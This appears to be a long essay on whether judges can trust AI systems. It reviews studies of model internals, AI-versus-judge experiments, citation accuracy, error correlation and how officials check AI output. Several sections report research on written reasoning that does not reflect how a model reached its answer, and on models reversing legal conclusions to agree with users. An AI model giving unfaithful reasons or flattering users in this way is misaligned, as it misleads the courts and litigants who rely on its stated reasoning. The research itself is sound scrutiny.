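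All the models date from early 2025 or before, so these percentages shouldn't be taken as the error rates of current systems. The point about exams doesn't depend on them. An employer can learn a lot about a law graduate from a bar exam because examiners know what mistakes law graduates make, but a new model might make different ones.

### Inference inside recent models

Newer evidence comes from inside commercial models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied several versions of Anthropic's Claude. They built a tool that estimates how strongly the model's internal state at a given moment disposes it to produce each word in its vocabulary, now or later. This lets them list concepts that are active inside the model but that it hasn't written.

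Researchers gave a model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model's internal pattern for "spider" was active, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In an arithmetic problem, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 became active in that order before the answer, 49.

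These models reach some answers through intermediate steps they never write down. A simple lookup of familiar phrases wouldn't do this.

Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the most active of these concepts throughout the middle of the model. At the strongest setting, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model could still write fluently, judge whether a text was positive or negative, and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. When it continued ordinary documents, it sometimes wrote text that was likely in general but missed what the passage implied.

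The same model still produces fluent text with much of its capacity for inference removed, which is strong evidence against judging understanding by style. If a model were similarly impaired when it read the eviction file, it would probably write a well-organised ruling for the tenant, because tenants usually win on those dates.

This evidence has limits. Anthropic was studying its own models, and the swaps failed in almost a third of trials even with the best model. The tool detects only concepts that match a single token, and legal concepts often take several. Questions about spiders are also very different from questions about a contested file of several hundred pages.

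Gurnee and colleagues compare their findings with a theory of conscious access in the brain, but they take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from invited experts, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the theory. A judge can decide whether to trust the model's reading of a lease before experts agree on whether the model is conscious.

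### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

A judge can't look inside a commercial model, but she can read the reasons it gives. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and they call it faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes how a model's written reasoning can fail to reflect how it reached its answer. In faithful reasoning, the prompt affects the answer through the written reasoning. But the model still has the prompt available when it writes the answer, so the prompt can also affect the answer directly. If the answer comes from this direct route, the reasoning may look sensible and agree with the answer without having produced it.

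*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues added a suggestion of a wrong answer to a question or changed the order of the multiple-choice options. These changes influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't change to reflect that influence. Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer changed when they inserted mistakes into its reasoning, replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler, or asked for an answer without any reasoning. If the answer stays the same in all three cases, the model probably didn't need the reasoning.

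Researchers still disagree about how unfaithful models' stated reasoning is, and even about what earlier tests found. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* reports that larger models were generally more faithful in Lanham's tests, while *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that the evidence of unfaithfulness was strongest for larger models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, but the comparison used only one multiple-choice exam and one kind of hint, which played on the models' tendency to agree with users.

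*Legibility is Not Interpretability*, from September 2026, cites evidence both for and against the view that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. Two 2025 studies found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. This fits the suppression experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, in which models that wrote out their steps on maths problems lost much less accuracy than models that answered directly. But a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues found that models often keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

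This second pattern may be especially likely in law. A model needs its written steps to do a long calculation, but a model that can write a good opinion for either side can pick a result without them. A party may also see only the finished opinion. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines another gap, between the reasoning that open-weight models write first and the answers they then give.

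Appeal courts review judgments largely through their reasons. Suppose the evidence about whether a landlord had read a letter is evenly balanced, and a system tends to favour the party whose brief comes first in the file. Each opinion it wrote would be plausible and cite real evidence. An appeal court could read a hundred of these opinions one by one and find nothing wrong with any of them.

If an opinion's stated reasons are sound and leave only one possible result, the ruling is right whatever produced it. But people tend to litigate cases where sound reasons could support either side, and in those cases sound reasons don't show that the ruling is right. Other landlords and tenants also rely on the stated reasons to know what to expect, and they can't do that if something other than those reasons determines the rulings.

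Human judges rationalise too, as Volokh says, but a court can rerun a model with changed inputs. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test that changes the factor cited as decisive and checks whether the answer changes as the stated reasoning implies. If the stated reason for a ruling in the landlord's favour is the coma, the court can remove the coma from the facts and run the case again. It can also swap the order of the briefs, which should not affect the ruling.

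Passing this kind of test shows that the stated reason mattered, but a factor the test didn't change may have mattered too. *Position* proposes that developers train models to pass such tests. That might make the stated reasons more faithful, but a court would then need to write its own cases, because a model can learn to pass familiar ones.

### What deference needs, and a test for it

A judge can believe a system's answers, just as a judge can believe a breathalyser's readings, without supposing that the system consciously understands anything or even has an internal model. But the system would have to be reliably right across the full range of cases a court would give it, including unusual ones.

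Nobody can test a system on every possible case, because people will keep producing facts that no tester thought of. An internal model would help with those. A system that keeps track of who knew what, and when, should be able to handle a coma, a letter in a language the landlord can't read, or post eaten by a dog, even if the test included none of them. Deference requires reliable performance, and evidence of an internal model is a reason to expect it in cases the test didn't cover.

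Fluent output is weak evidence that a system understands, and so is a correct statement of a legal rule. A system that ignores every unusual fact can still score well on average if such facts are rare, just as a Connect Four player who picks columns at random usually makes legal moves.

A better test would use pairs of new case files. Experienced lawyers would write the files, keep them unpublished, and agree on the answers in advance. In some pairs, the files would differ in a single decisive fact, so the result should change. In others, they would differ only in legally irrelevant ways, such as the order of the documents or the wording of a witness statement, and the result should stay the same. The two types of pair correspond to Vafa and colleagues' distinction and compression measures. A system would pass a pair only if it got both files right. The system that ignores unusual facts would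 fail every pair of the first type.

A court that wanted to be 95% confident that a system fails fewer than 1% of pairs would need to see it pass about 300 pairs in a row, because a system that failed 1% would still have about a 5% chance of passing 299 (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). Judges should take the same test, because a system that fails 3% of pairs may still deserve belief if judges fail 10%.

Passing the test would be evidence only about disputes like the ones in it, and some kinds of dispute would be hard to test this way. In child custody cases, for example, the lawyers writing the files might not agree on the answers.

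## How AI decisions compare with those of human judges

Few researchers have given the same case to an AI system and to real judges, partly because judges are hard to recruit. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, avoided this problem by giving GPT-4o a case that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment.

### Two experiments with federal judges

The case was a simulated appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had adapted from a real prosecution at the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They varied whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically, and whether the lower court's decision agreed or conflicted with precedent. Someone who decided by the law alone would react to the precedent and ignore the portrayal.

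GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as did law students in the same experiment. Legal scholars call this approach formalism, because it applies the stated rule without regard to sympathy or the justice of the result. Sympathy did influence the judges, and precedent constrained them less.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They describe the attempts in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude wrote and they lightly edited. They asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and told it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

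Only seven or eight of the 31 judges read each of the four versions of the file, so the size of the sympathy effect is uncertain. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that the defendant's attributes influenced the judges at the margins.

In the second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, a driver gave a friend a lift, the friend was injured in an accident, and the judge had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the claim. Some participants had to apply a rule, which fixes the answer in advance, such as using the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to apply a standard, which leaves more to judgment, such as using the law of the state most closely connected to the dispute. The experiment also varied where the accident happened and which party deserved sympathy.

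*Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, a legal blog post by Lawtee, reports how AI models compared with 61 federal judges who had already answered the same question. GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer 100% of the time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, but some other models departed from the law.

The judges' 52% is barely above the 50% expected from random guessing between the two possible answers. If each judge gave one answer, the 95% confidence interval is about 40% to 64%, so the judges as a group did no measurably better than chance.

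Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but they concede that a judge applying a standard may simply be using the discretion it gives her. If that explained most of the errors, judges should have made far fewer under the rule. They did make fewer, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and with so few judges this is weak evidence either way. Posner said in his lecture that the judges occasionally got facts or law wrong, so at least some of the errors were ordinary mistakes.

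GPT-5's perfect score is less informative than it looks because the test used only eight versions of one legal question (three factors with two settings each). Running the model on them many times doesn't add new questions. Even if all eight counted as separate questions, a system that got 30% of such questions wrong would have about a 6% chance of answering all eight correctly (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06).

The models' training data may also have included accounts of the experiments. The University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* dates Spamann and Klöhn's findings to 2016, years before GPT-4o existed.

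### Whether departing from the rule is a strength

Posner and Saran don't take these results as a victory for AI. Norton (2025), a federal bankruptcy judge, quotes their claim that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength". Judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result. Posner and Saran add that GPT decided much as the students did, so anyone who thinks professionals judge better than students has to conclude that they also judge better than GPT.

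The comparison with students is a weak argument. Students lack many things a judge needs, such as experience with witnesses and running a trial, but they could still be right about a point of law. Anyone who claims the students were wrong here would have to show that the judges' departures were improvements.

Neither experiment does that. A judge can depart from the law by bending a rule to spare someone an absurd punishment, or by going easy on a defendant because he seems likeable. Sympathy was supposed to be legally irrelevant in the first experiment, so the judges' response to it looks more like the second kind of departure. A defender of the judges would need to find cases in which the rule itself produces a bad result and check whether judges depart from it mainly in those cases.

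Posner's lecture offers a plausible explanation of why the models are formalists. Judges publish opinions that justify their rulings by law, even when something else influenced them. A model trained on those opinions learns what Posner calls the official story, but not the motives the judges left out.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested how people and AI models decide cases when law and justice conflict. In six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions on short invented cases, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced law and justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to do justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference.

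So these models apply almost exclusively whichever criterion the prompt names, rather than always favoring rules. A court that bought such a system would settle the balance between law and justice when it wrote the prompt, before seeing any of the cases. Katz and Zamir made the models somewhat less formalistic by asking them to consider sympathy or to predict what a judge would do, but the models stayed far more rigid than people. Posner and Saran had no success with similar prompts.

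A model that ignores sympathy in one experiment can still be swayed by other irrelevant facts. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports that models showed a smaller halo effect than people, meaning that prestige swayed the models less, but a larger virtuous victim effect, in which someone seems morally better because another person has wronged them. The results varied between models and between runs.

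### A 2026 test on real criminal cases

In *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on a task closer to real courtroom decisions. They collected 256 concluded criminal cases from 18 countries and used 128 of them in the test. Each system received the evidence, including audio, images and text, along with candidate statutes and comparable precedents, and had to name the charge, the outcome and the sentence.

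Lawyers wrote three judgments for each case: the court's actual decision, one that applied the statute regardless of the circumstances, and one that relied on unsupported legal grounds. Tu and colleagues then measured which of the three was closest to each AI system's outcome. GPT-5.6's outcome was closest to the court's decision in 120 of the 128 cases, and Claude Sonnet 5's was in 108.

The four commercial models' misses were mostly formalist, with 39 of the 53 closest to the judgment that ignored the circumstances. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did much worse, and most of their misses went the other way, towards unsupported grounds. Formalism therefore seems to be a tendency of the stronger commercial models rather than of language models in general. The numbers for individual models are small, though, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's twelve misses split seven to five.

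GPT-5.6 matched real courts 94% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with Katz and Zamir's finding, because a model that couldn't combine law with circumstances shouldn't do so well. The difference may be because GPT-5.6 is a newer model and the precedents in its file showed how courts had treated similar circumstances. It may also have recognised some of the cases, since Tu and colleagues used ones whose recordings were already public. Although they changed the names and withheld the outcomes, GPT-5.6 gave exactly the right sentence in 85% of the cases, which is surprisingly high given that the same charge can lead to very different punishments.

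This test can't show that a model is better than a judge, because it treats the court's decision as correct. If a judge's sentence was too harsh, a model that gave a fairer one would lose marks.

### The same facts, different models

Posner and Saran's title refers to "Judge AI", as if there were one such judge. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, describes a study that suggests otherwise. He and Matthew Krzus asked five AI systems for advice on breaking contracts and collected 158,388 decisions. (Rizner works for Filevine, which sells legal AI, and the company published the working paper.)

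They used a classic puzzle about breaking a contract for a better offer. Suppose a carpenter has agreed to build a cabinet for one customer, and another then offers much more for the same week's work. The carpenter could break the first contract, compensate the first customer, and still earn more. Some lawyers think he should, because a contract only requires him to perform or pay. Others think he would be breaking a promise, and that money alone can't make up for that.

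In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breach 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%. All the models correctly calculated that breach became profitable once the outside offer reached about $2,001, so arithmetic doesn't explain the difference. Rizner suggests the models may have different normative guardrails.

Telling a model to act as the client's attorney had no consistent effect either. It raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate of recommending breach by 24.4 percentage points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21.0, while GPT-5 recommended breach 100% of the time with or without the instruction. On average, the models recommended breach 8.9 points more often when the contract specified in advance what a breach would cost. Earlier experiments had found the same effect in people.

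Advising a client is different from deciding a case. The law here leaves the choice to the client, which may be why the models disagreed so much. In *Silicon Formalism*, the law determined the answer, and both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro got it right. When the law leaves a question open, a language model's answer probably depends on how its developer trained it. A judge who uses such a model to decide whether a party acted reasonably may be adopting a company's view of commercial morality without knowing it.

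AI models can also disagree about constitutional law. The Third Amendment forbids quartering soldiers in private houses in peacetime without the owner's consent. Coan and Surden (2024), in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, asked ChatGPT and Claude whether it also stops a state governor from moving in uninvited. ChatGPT said no because a governor isn't a soldier, while Claude said yes because the amendment protects homes from government intrusion.

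Coan and Surden then had both systems decide two recent U.S. Supreme Court cases, on abortion and on affirmative action in university admissions. Without further instructions, both systems followed the older precedents and upheld abortion rights and affirmative action. When told to apply originalism, which reads the Constitution according to its original meaning, they overruled those precedents. When Coan and Surden replied with standard counterarguments, both systems consistently changed their answers.

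The models' reversals look more like a tendency to agree with the user than like a judge's justified change of mind after hearing an argument. The counterarguments were standard ones that had almost certainly appeared many times in the training data, so they gave the models little new information. Coan and Surden conclude that AI moves moral and political judgment in constitutional law to whoever chooses the model and writes the prompt, rather than removing it.

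Their test also differs from a trial, where both sides argue before the judge decides. Suttle and Lillis (2026) came closer to that setting in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They took 15 appeals on which the judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Stronger and weaker models argued each side, and other models acted as judge. A model is responding to advocacy if its ruling changes when one side gets a better advocate but the facts and law stay the same. Split appeals have no agreed right answer, but the experiment doesn't need one to measure how easily arguments sway a model.

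Coan and Surden also cite earlier research, mostly outside law, in which larger models and models with reasoning training were harder to persuade. Their result may therefore exaggerate the problem for current systems. Human judges may also be swayed by skilled argument, since clients pay a great deal for good advocates.

### Rules that models don't follow

In *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, Dahl and Martínez (2026) tested whether models are good at following rules in general, as a perfect score on a choice-of-law question might suggest. They used the *Bluebook*, a manual of more than 500 pages that tells American lawyers how to format citations. Its rules are public and explicit, and they require much less judgment than most law. For example, when "e.g." follows another signal, one rule requires an italic comma before "e.g." and an ordinary comma after it.

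Dahl and Martínez gave six models all the information about a source and asked for a correct citation. On average, the models were correct 42.6% of the time. Claude Opus 5 did best, at 51.3%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did worst, at 22.7%. Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy only from 42.2% to 47.5%. Giving the models the rules raised accuracy to only 63.1%.

The marking was so strict that an answer in the wrong typeface counted as wrong. On law-review citations, the harder half of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy in reasoning mode was 25.3%, or 64.5% when typeface was ignored. But some mistakes would matter in court. One model cited a reversed decision without mentioning that the higher court had reversed it "on other grounds", which makes a usable precedent look worthless. Another invented a page reference for an unpublished case.

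Dahl and Martínez also had a reasoning model take the *Bluebook* exams that five leading law reviews use to choose student editors. On four of the five, it scored below every student who was selected. They conclude that it consistently underperformed humans, which is a fair description of how it compared with the successful candidates. Among all applicants, it ranked near the middle at two schools (131st of 291 and 44th of 85) and last of 119 at a third.

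The best method used the model only to pick out the parts of the citation, such as the court and the year, and ordinary software to apply the formatting rules. This raised accuracy to 85.5%. A court could split the work the same way for filing deadlines and benefit calculations, with the model only reading the documents and a program applying the rule exactly.

The *Bluebook* results and the choice-of-law results are compatible, because a model can be formalist, giving weight only to the legal rule, and still apply many rules wrongly. Lawyers and judges have written at length about which state's law governs an accident, so the models had many worked examples to learn from. They probably had far fewer examples of how to cite electronic state statutes, a task on which they scored 6.6%.

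### What a tidy case leaves out

Posner and Saran gave their participants the facts of the case. In a real lawsuit over the car accident, the parties might disagree about who was driving, how fast, and whether the passenger's back hurt before the crash. Someone has to resolve these disputes before choosing between Kansas and Nebraska law, and trial judges spend much of their time doing so. None of the participants had to do this work, but its absence probably helped the model more than the human judges, because the model has never watched a witness testify.

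This is less of a problem for the war-crimes case, because appeal judges normally work from documents too. But the judges in both experiments lacked things they would have in a real case. A federal judge with an unfamiliar choice-of-law question would normally read briefs from both sides, ask a clerk for a memo, and know that the outcome affected somebody. The 52% may therefore underestimate how often judges answer such questions correctly at work.

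Suttle and Lillis's method does not require a right answer, but their cases are even tidier. A model summarized each case from the published opinions in three paragraphs of facts and two of argument, and judges had already decided which facts mattered when they wrote those opinions.

Researchers can mark a decision right or wrong only if the law gives a clear answer, and in such cases a formalist is bound to score well. A judge's experience might matter most in cases where lawyers disagree about the answer, and researchers can't mark those decisions. *Silicon Formalism* is good evidence that recent models can apply a clear rule to agreed facts more reliably than a judge working alone, but it provides very little evidence about the rest of judging.

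### Errors that scatter and errors that repeat

Even if judges and an AI system make equally many mistakes, the mistakes are distributed differently. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes substantial variation in judges' bail decisions, even in similar cases. Arbel and Hoffman collect studies of influences unrelated to the case. In one, judges in Louisiana gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly. In another, the share of favourable parole rulings fell during a session and recovered after the judges' meal break, though critics replied that the analysis had overlooked other factors.

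Football results don't affect the decisions of a model with fixed settings. Katz and Zamir found much less variation in the models' decisions than in people's. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found that models often differed from people in how much their answers varied, even when the models' average answer was within the human range.

Suppose 1,000 cases raise the same legal question, and each judge has a 10% chance of getting it wrong, independently of the others. The expected number of wrong decisions is 100, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. For N cases and an error rate of p, the expected number is Np and the standard deviation is √(Np(1 − p)).

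Now suppose one model decides all 1,000 cases and always answers this question the same way. If there is a 10% chance that its answer is wrong, the expected number of wrong decisions is still 100. But the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000, and the standard deviation is N√(p(1 − p)), or 300.

Errors are easier to notice when they vary from judge to judge, because judges who disagree issue conflicting rulings. When federal appeals courts split over whether pointing a gun "physically restrained" a victim, Judge Rosenbaum could count the courts on each side. If one model had written all those rulings, the courts would not have split, and a wrong answer would have looked like settled law.

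A panel of judges can also correct errors that its members don't share. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If three copies of a model all make the same mistakes, their majority is right no more often than a single copy.

It also matters whether errors consistently favour one side. If judges err at random, their mistakes hurt both landlords and tenants, whereas a model that consistently misinterprets the law in landlords' favour hurts only tenants. Each wrong decision is equally bad for the person who loses, but consistent errors also change what tenants as a group can expect from the law.

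Human courts can repeat errors as well. When an appeal court misreads a statute, its precedent binds every court below it and often its own later judges, as in *Deleon*. But a precedent is public, so lawyers know what to challenge. A model's mistaken assumption may not be written down anywhere, and a litigant who sees only her own ruling can't know that many others contain the same mistake.

But one correction to a model reaches every court that uses it, so it is worth spending far more on looking for errors in a model than anyone would spend on one judge. Courts could also use several models, but the models in the breach study differed by 96 percentage points, so a litigant's result could depend on which product her county had bought.

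### A trial on real cases

A convincing comparison would use cases of one kind, such as evictions, and only new ones, so that no model could have seen the outcomes. The judge assigned to each case would decide it as usual, and only her ruling would take effect. A second judge and the AI system would each decide the case from the same documents and a recording of the hearing. The system's version and prompt would be fixed in advance, and neither judge nor the system would see the others' answers.

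The rate at which the two judges disagree would provide a baseline. If they reached different results in 15% of cases and the system also differed from each of them in about 15%, then replacing a judge with the system would change outcomes about as often as replacing her with a colleague. The Los Angeles pilot, which runs an AI tool on motions that judges have already decided, lacks this baseline because only one judge ruled on each motion. When the tool differs from that judge, nobody can tell whether a second judge would have differed too.

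A panel of experienced lawyers would then examine the cases in which the system and the assigned judge disagreed. They would have the full file and time to check the sources, and an editor would put both rulings into the same format to hide which one came from the system. For each pair, the panel would decide which ruling follows the law better and which one the court should have given. If the judges did worse on the first question but better on the second, that would support Posner and Saran's view that departing from rules can be a strength. If they did worse on both, their departures would look like mistakes.

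The trial would need to be fairly large. If the system and the judges disagreed in 15% of 1,000 cases, the panel would have 150 pairs of rulings to compare. If it preferred the system's ruling in 60% of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 68%, which is enough to conclude that the system did better. With only 300 cases there would be 45 pairs, and the interval would run from about 46% to 74%, which includes 50%, a tie.

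A panel can miss the same things the models miss, so the researchers should also follow the cases afterwards. Sometimes a bank record or a new witness later shows what happened, which would provide a check that doesn't depend on lawyers' opinions. The researchers should also look for groups of similar errors, which an overall average could hide.

Judges may not want to take part in such tests. *The Judge Variable* (2025) proposes giving judges identical files in a blind test, but reports that recruiting them proved impractical and that they tend to take offence at the suggestion that their rulings are inconsistent. Still, recruitment is possible, since 31 federal judges agreed to decide the war-crimes appeal and 61 agreed to decide the car-accident case. A court considering buying an AI system is also better placed than an outside researcher to run a test, because it can make the test a condition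 of the purchase.

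## Whether judges and officials check what AI systems write

Courts that use language models usually promise that a person will review the output. Comparing a judge with an AI system doesn't test this arrangement. If the system writes and a judge or clerk checks, the accuracy of the result depends on how well they check. In the earlier calculation, a reviewer improved on a good system only if she overrode its mistakes much more often than its correct answers, which she can't do if she judges the output by how well it reads.

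### Why fluent text is convincing

People are more inclined to believe what they find easy to read. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. Participants judged slightly more of the legible statements to be true. Readers may likewise be more inclined to believe clear legal prose, and a language model writes clearly whether or not its answer is right.

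In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether readers can tell when a model is right. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a model's answer and, usually, its explanation. Some questions were multiple-choice, on academic and professional subjects, and others were trivia. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models, from the GPT and PaLM families, were right only 50% to 63% of the time, because the researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure.

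On the multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Given one correct and one incorrect answer with the models' usual explanations, a participant rated the correct one higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models assigned the correct answer a higher probability 75% to 78% of the time. So these probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations didn't convey.

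The researchers then varied the explanations. Longer ones made participants more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. Participants were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure".

For the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to choose an answer themselves. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. The participants knew little about the subjects, so going along with the model was sensible. A judge would presumably do better in a field she knows, and the models are old. But judges also use AI to learn about unfamiliar areas of law, where they are more like the participants.

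Lay readers may prefer a model's legal advice to a lawyer's. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 288 people in the UK, using questions about traffic, planning and property law. In the first two, participants rated on a nine-point scale how willing they would be to act on each piece of advice. When they didn't know who had written it, they were significantly more willing to act on the model's. In the third, other participants did better than chance at telling which advice came from the model and which from a lawyer.

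One question concerned a neighbour who seemed about to knock down his house without planning permission. The lawyer's advice cited the general rule that demolition needs permission. The model's advice cited a section it described as covering conservation areas, although the question didn't mention one. A reader with no legal training would be unlikely to notice the difference. The experiments measured willingness to act on the advice, not whether it was right. The two kinds of advice also differed in length and complexity, so several features of the text could explain the preference.

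Some people do act on legal advice from AI. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) analysed 153 first-hand accounts on Reddit from people who had used AI for a real legal problem. Only a minority described checking the advice, for example by asking a second model or posting it for other users to criticise. Owens and colleagues conclude that people usually act on the advice because it sounds like a lawyer's and reassures them. That may be true, but some people may have checked the advice without mentioning it in their posts.

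### When officials accept advice and when they reject it

Judges and civil servants have training and a duty to check, so they might behave differently. Three experiments in the Netherlands tested this for public decisions. In the first, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. This comparison would not detect people trusting both sources too much.

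The second experiment found a different problem, selective adherence, in which people accept advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference. Reviewers who behave this way do sometimes override the system, but they let its mistakes stand when those mistakes confirm their prejudices.

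The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither tendency. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. But the earlier participants were ordinary citizens, so the civil servants' training could also explain the difference.

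More evidence about judges comes from risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another offence. The tools that produce them are much simpler than language models; the Public Safety Assessment, a prominent American one, uses nine factors. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review what happens when judges receive such scores.

In the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, judges' decisions matched the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation 70% of the time. Neither kind of error, releasing people who reoffended or being too strict with people who wouldn't have, differed significantly in frequency from the control group. The 70% doesn't show how much the tool influenced judges, because they would often have made the same decision without it. Measuring that influence would require comparing the 70% with how often judges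 made the recommended decision without seeing the recommendation.

Judges often override these tools, and their reasons vary in quality. Stevenson and Doleac studied a tool that Virginia introduced to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Judges' departures from its advice, usually toward leniency, were related to an offender's age, marital status and employment. Race also mattered, with Black offenders receiving longer sentences. The tool's influence on sentencing shrank over time, which suggests that judges were not becoming dependent on it.

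Angelova and colleagues studied whether judges improved bail decisions by overriding an algorithm. Some of the 62 judges in their study did better than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances, so they seem to have used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which wasn't a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

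Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the research shows no sign of over-reliance and should ease fears of automation bias. That seems fair for risk scores, at least in the few American settings that researchers have studied well. The research is less reassuring about draft rulings. A judge can ignore a risk score without extra work, because it is a number that bears on only part of a decision. A draft ruling covers the whole decision and supplies the reasons, so a judge who rejects it has to write another. I expect judges to accept drafts more readily, though the risk-score studies can't test this.

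Whether people rely too much on an AI system or too little seems to depend on what else they have to go on. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study had little knowledge of their own and mostly went along with the model. Judges setting bail see the defendant, have years of practice and hold their own views about leniency, and they often disregard the risk score. A tired judge reading an AI-written draft on an unfamiliar statute is in a position more like that of the study's participants.

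### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) gave working judges a chatbot called JudgeGPT, which they built with Pakistan's judiciary using OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, and its footnotes link to the passages it found. The researchers enrolled 1,559 trial judges from 118 courts, about half the country's trial judiciary, and randomly assigned them to three groups.

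| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in court work | 56 | 212 |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | 10 | 25 |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law | – | – |

The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures and practical assignments. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting, and learned to check the output against its sources. As the table shows, judges who had the tool without this course used it much less.

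Court records were available only for whole districts, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by how many of their judges were in the first class, which began in March 2024. Districts with more of these judges resolved more cases that year. In the median district, where about 20% of judges had received the tool and the targeted course, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total.

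This estimate may be too high. If a fifth of the judges produced a 6.3% increase for the whole district, each of them must have resolved nearly a third more cases, assuming they had average caseloads and nobody else sped up. But judges with targeted training sent only about five prompts a week each over the first 40 weeks, while the average judge decided about 27 cases a week. Those five prompts would have to save a great deal of time to account for the increase.

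Enrolment was also voluntary, so a district's share of trained judges depended partly on how many of its judges wanted to take part. Mehmood and colleagues found that the districts were similar before the programme and had differed little in trend in earlier years, so this is less of a concern. The evidence that the programme helped courts resolve more cases is fairly good, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

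### How training changed what judges asked for

In nearly 60% of the prompts in the chat logs, judges asked JudgeGPT for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge asked JudgeGPT to assess what the right decision was, supply the reasoning, or write an opinion or order without much guidance.

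Mehmood and colleagues say that judges don't appear to use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. The last group of prompts weakens that conclusion a little, though a judge can ask for a complete opinion and then reject it. In the American survey, only 1.8% of judges said they used AI to make decisions. The JudgeGPT figure counts prompts and the survey figure counts judges, so they aren't directly comparable, but logs can include uses that people might not report in a questionnaire.

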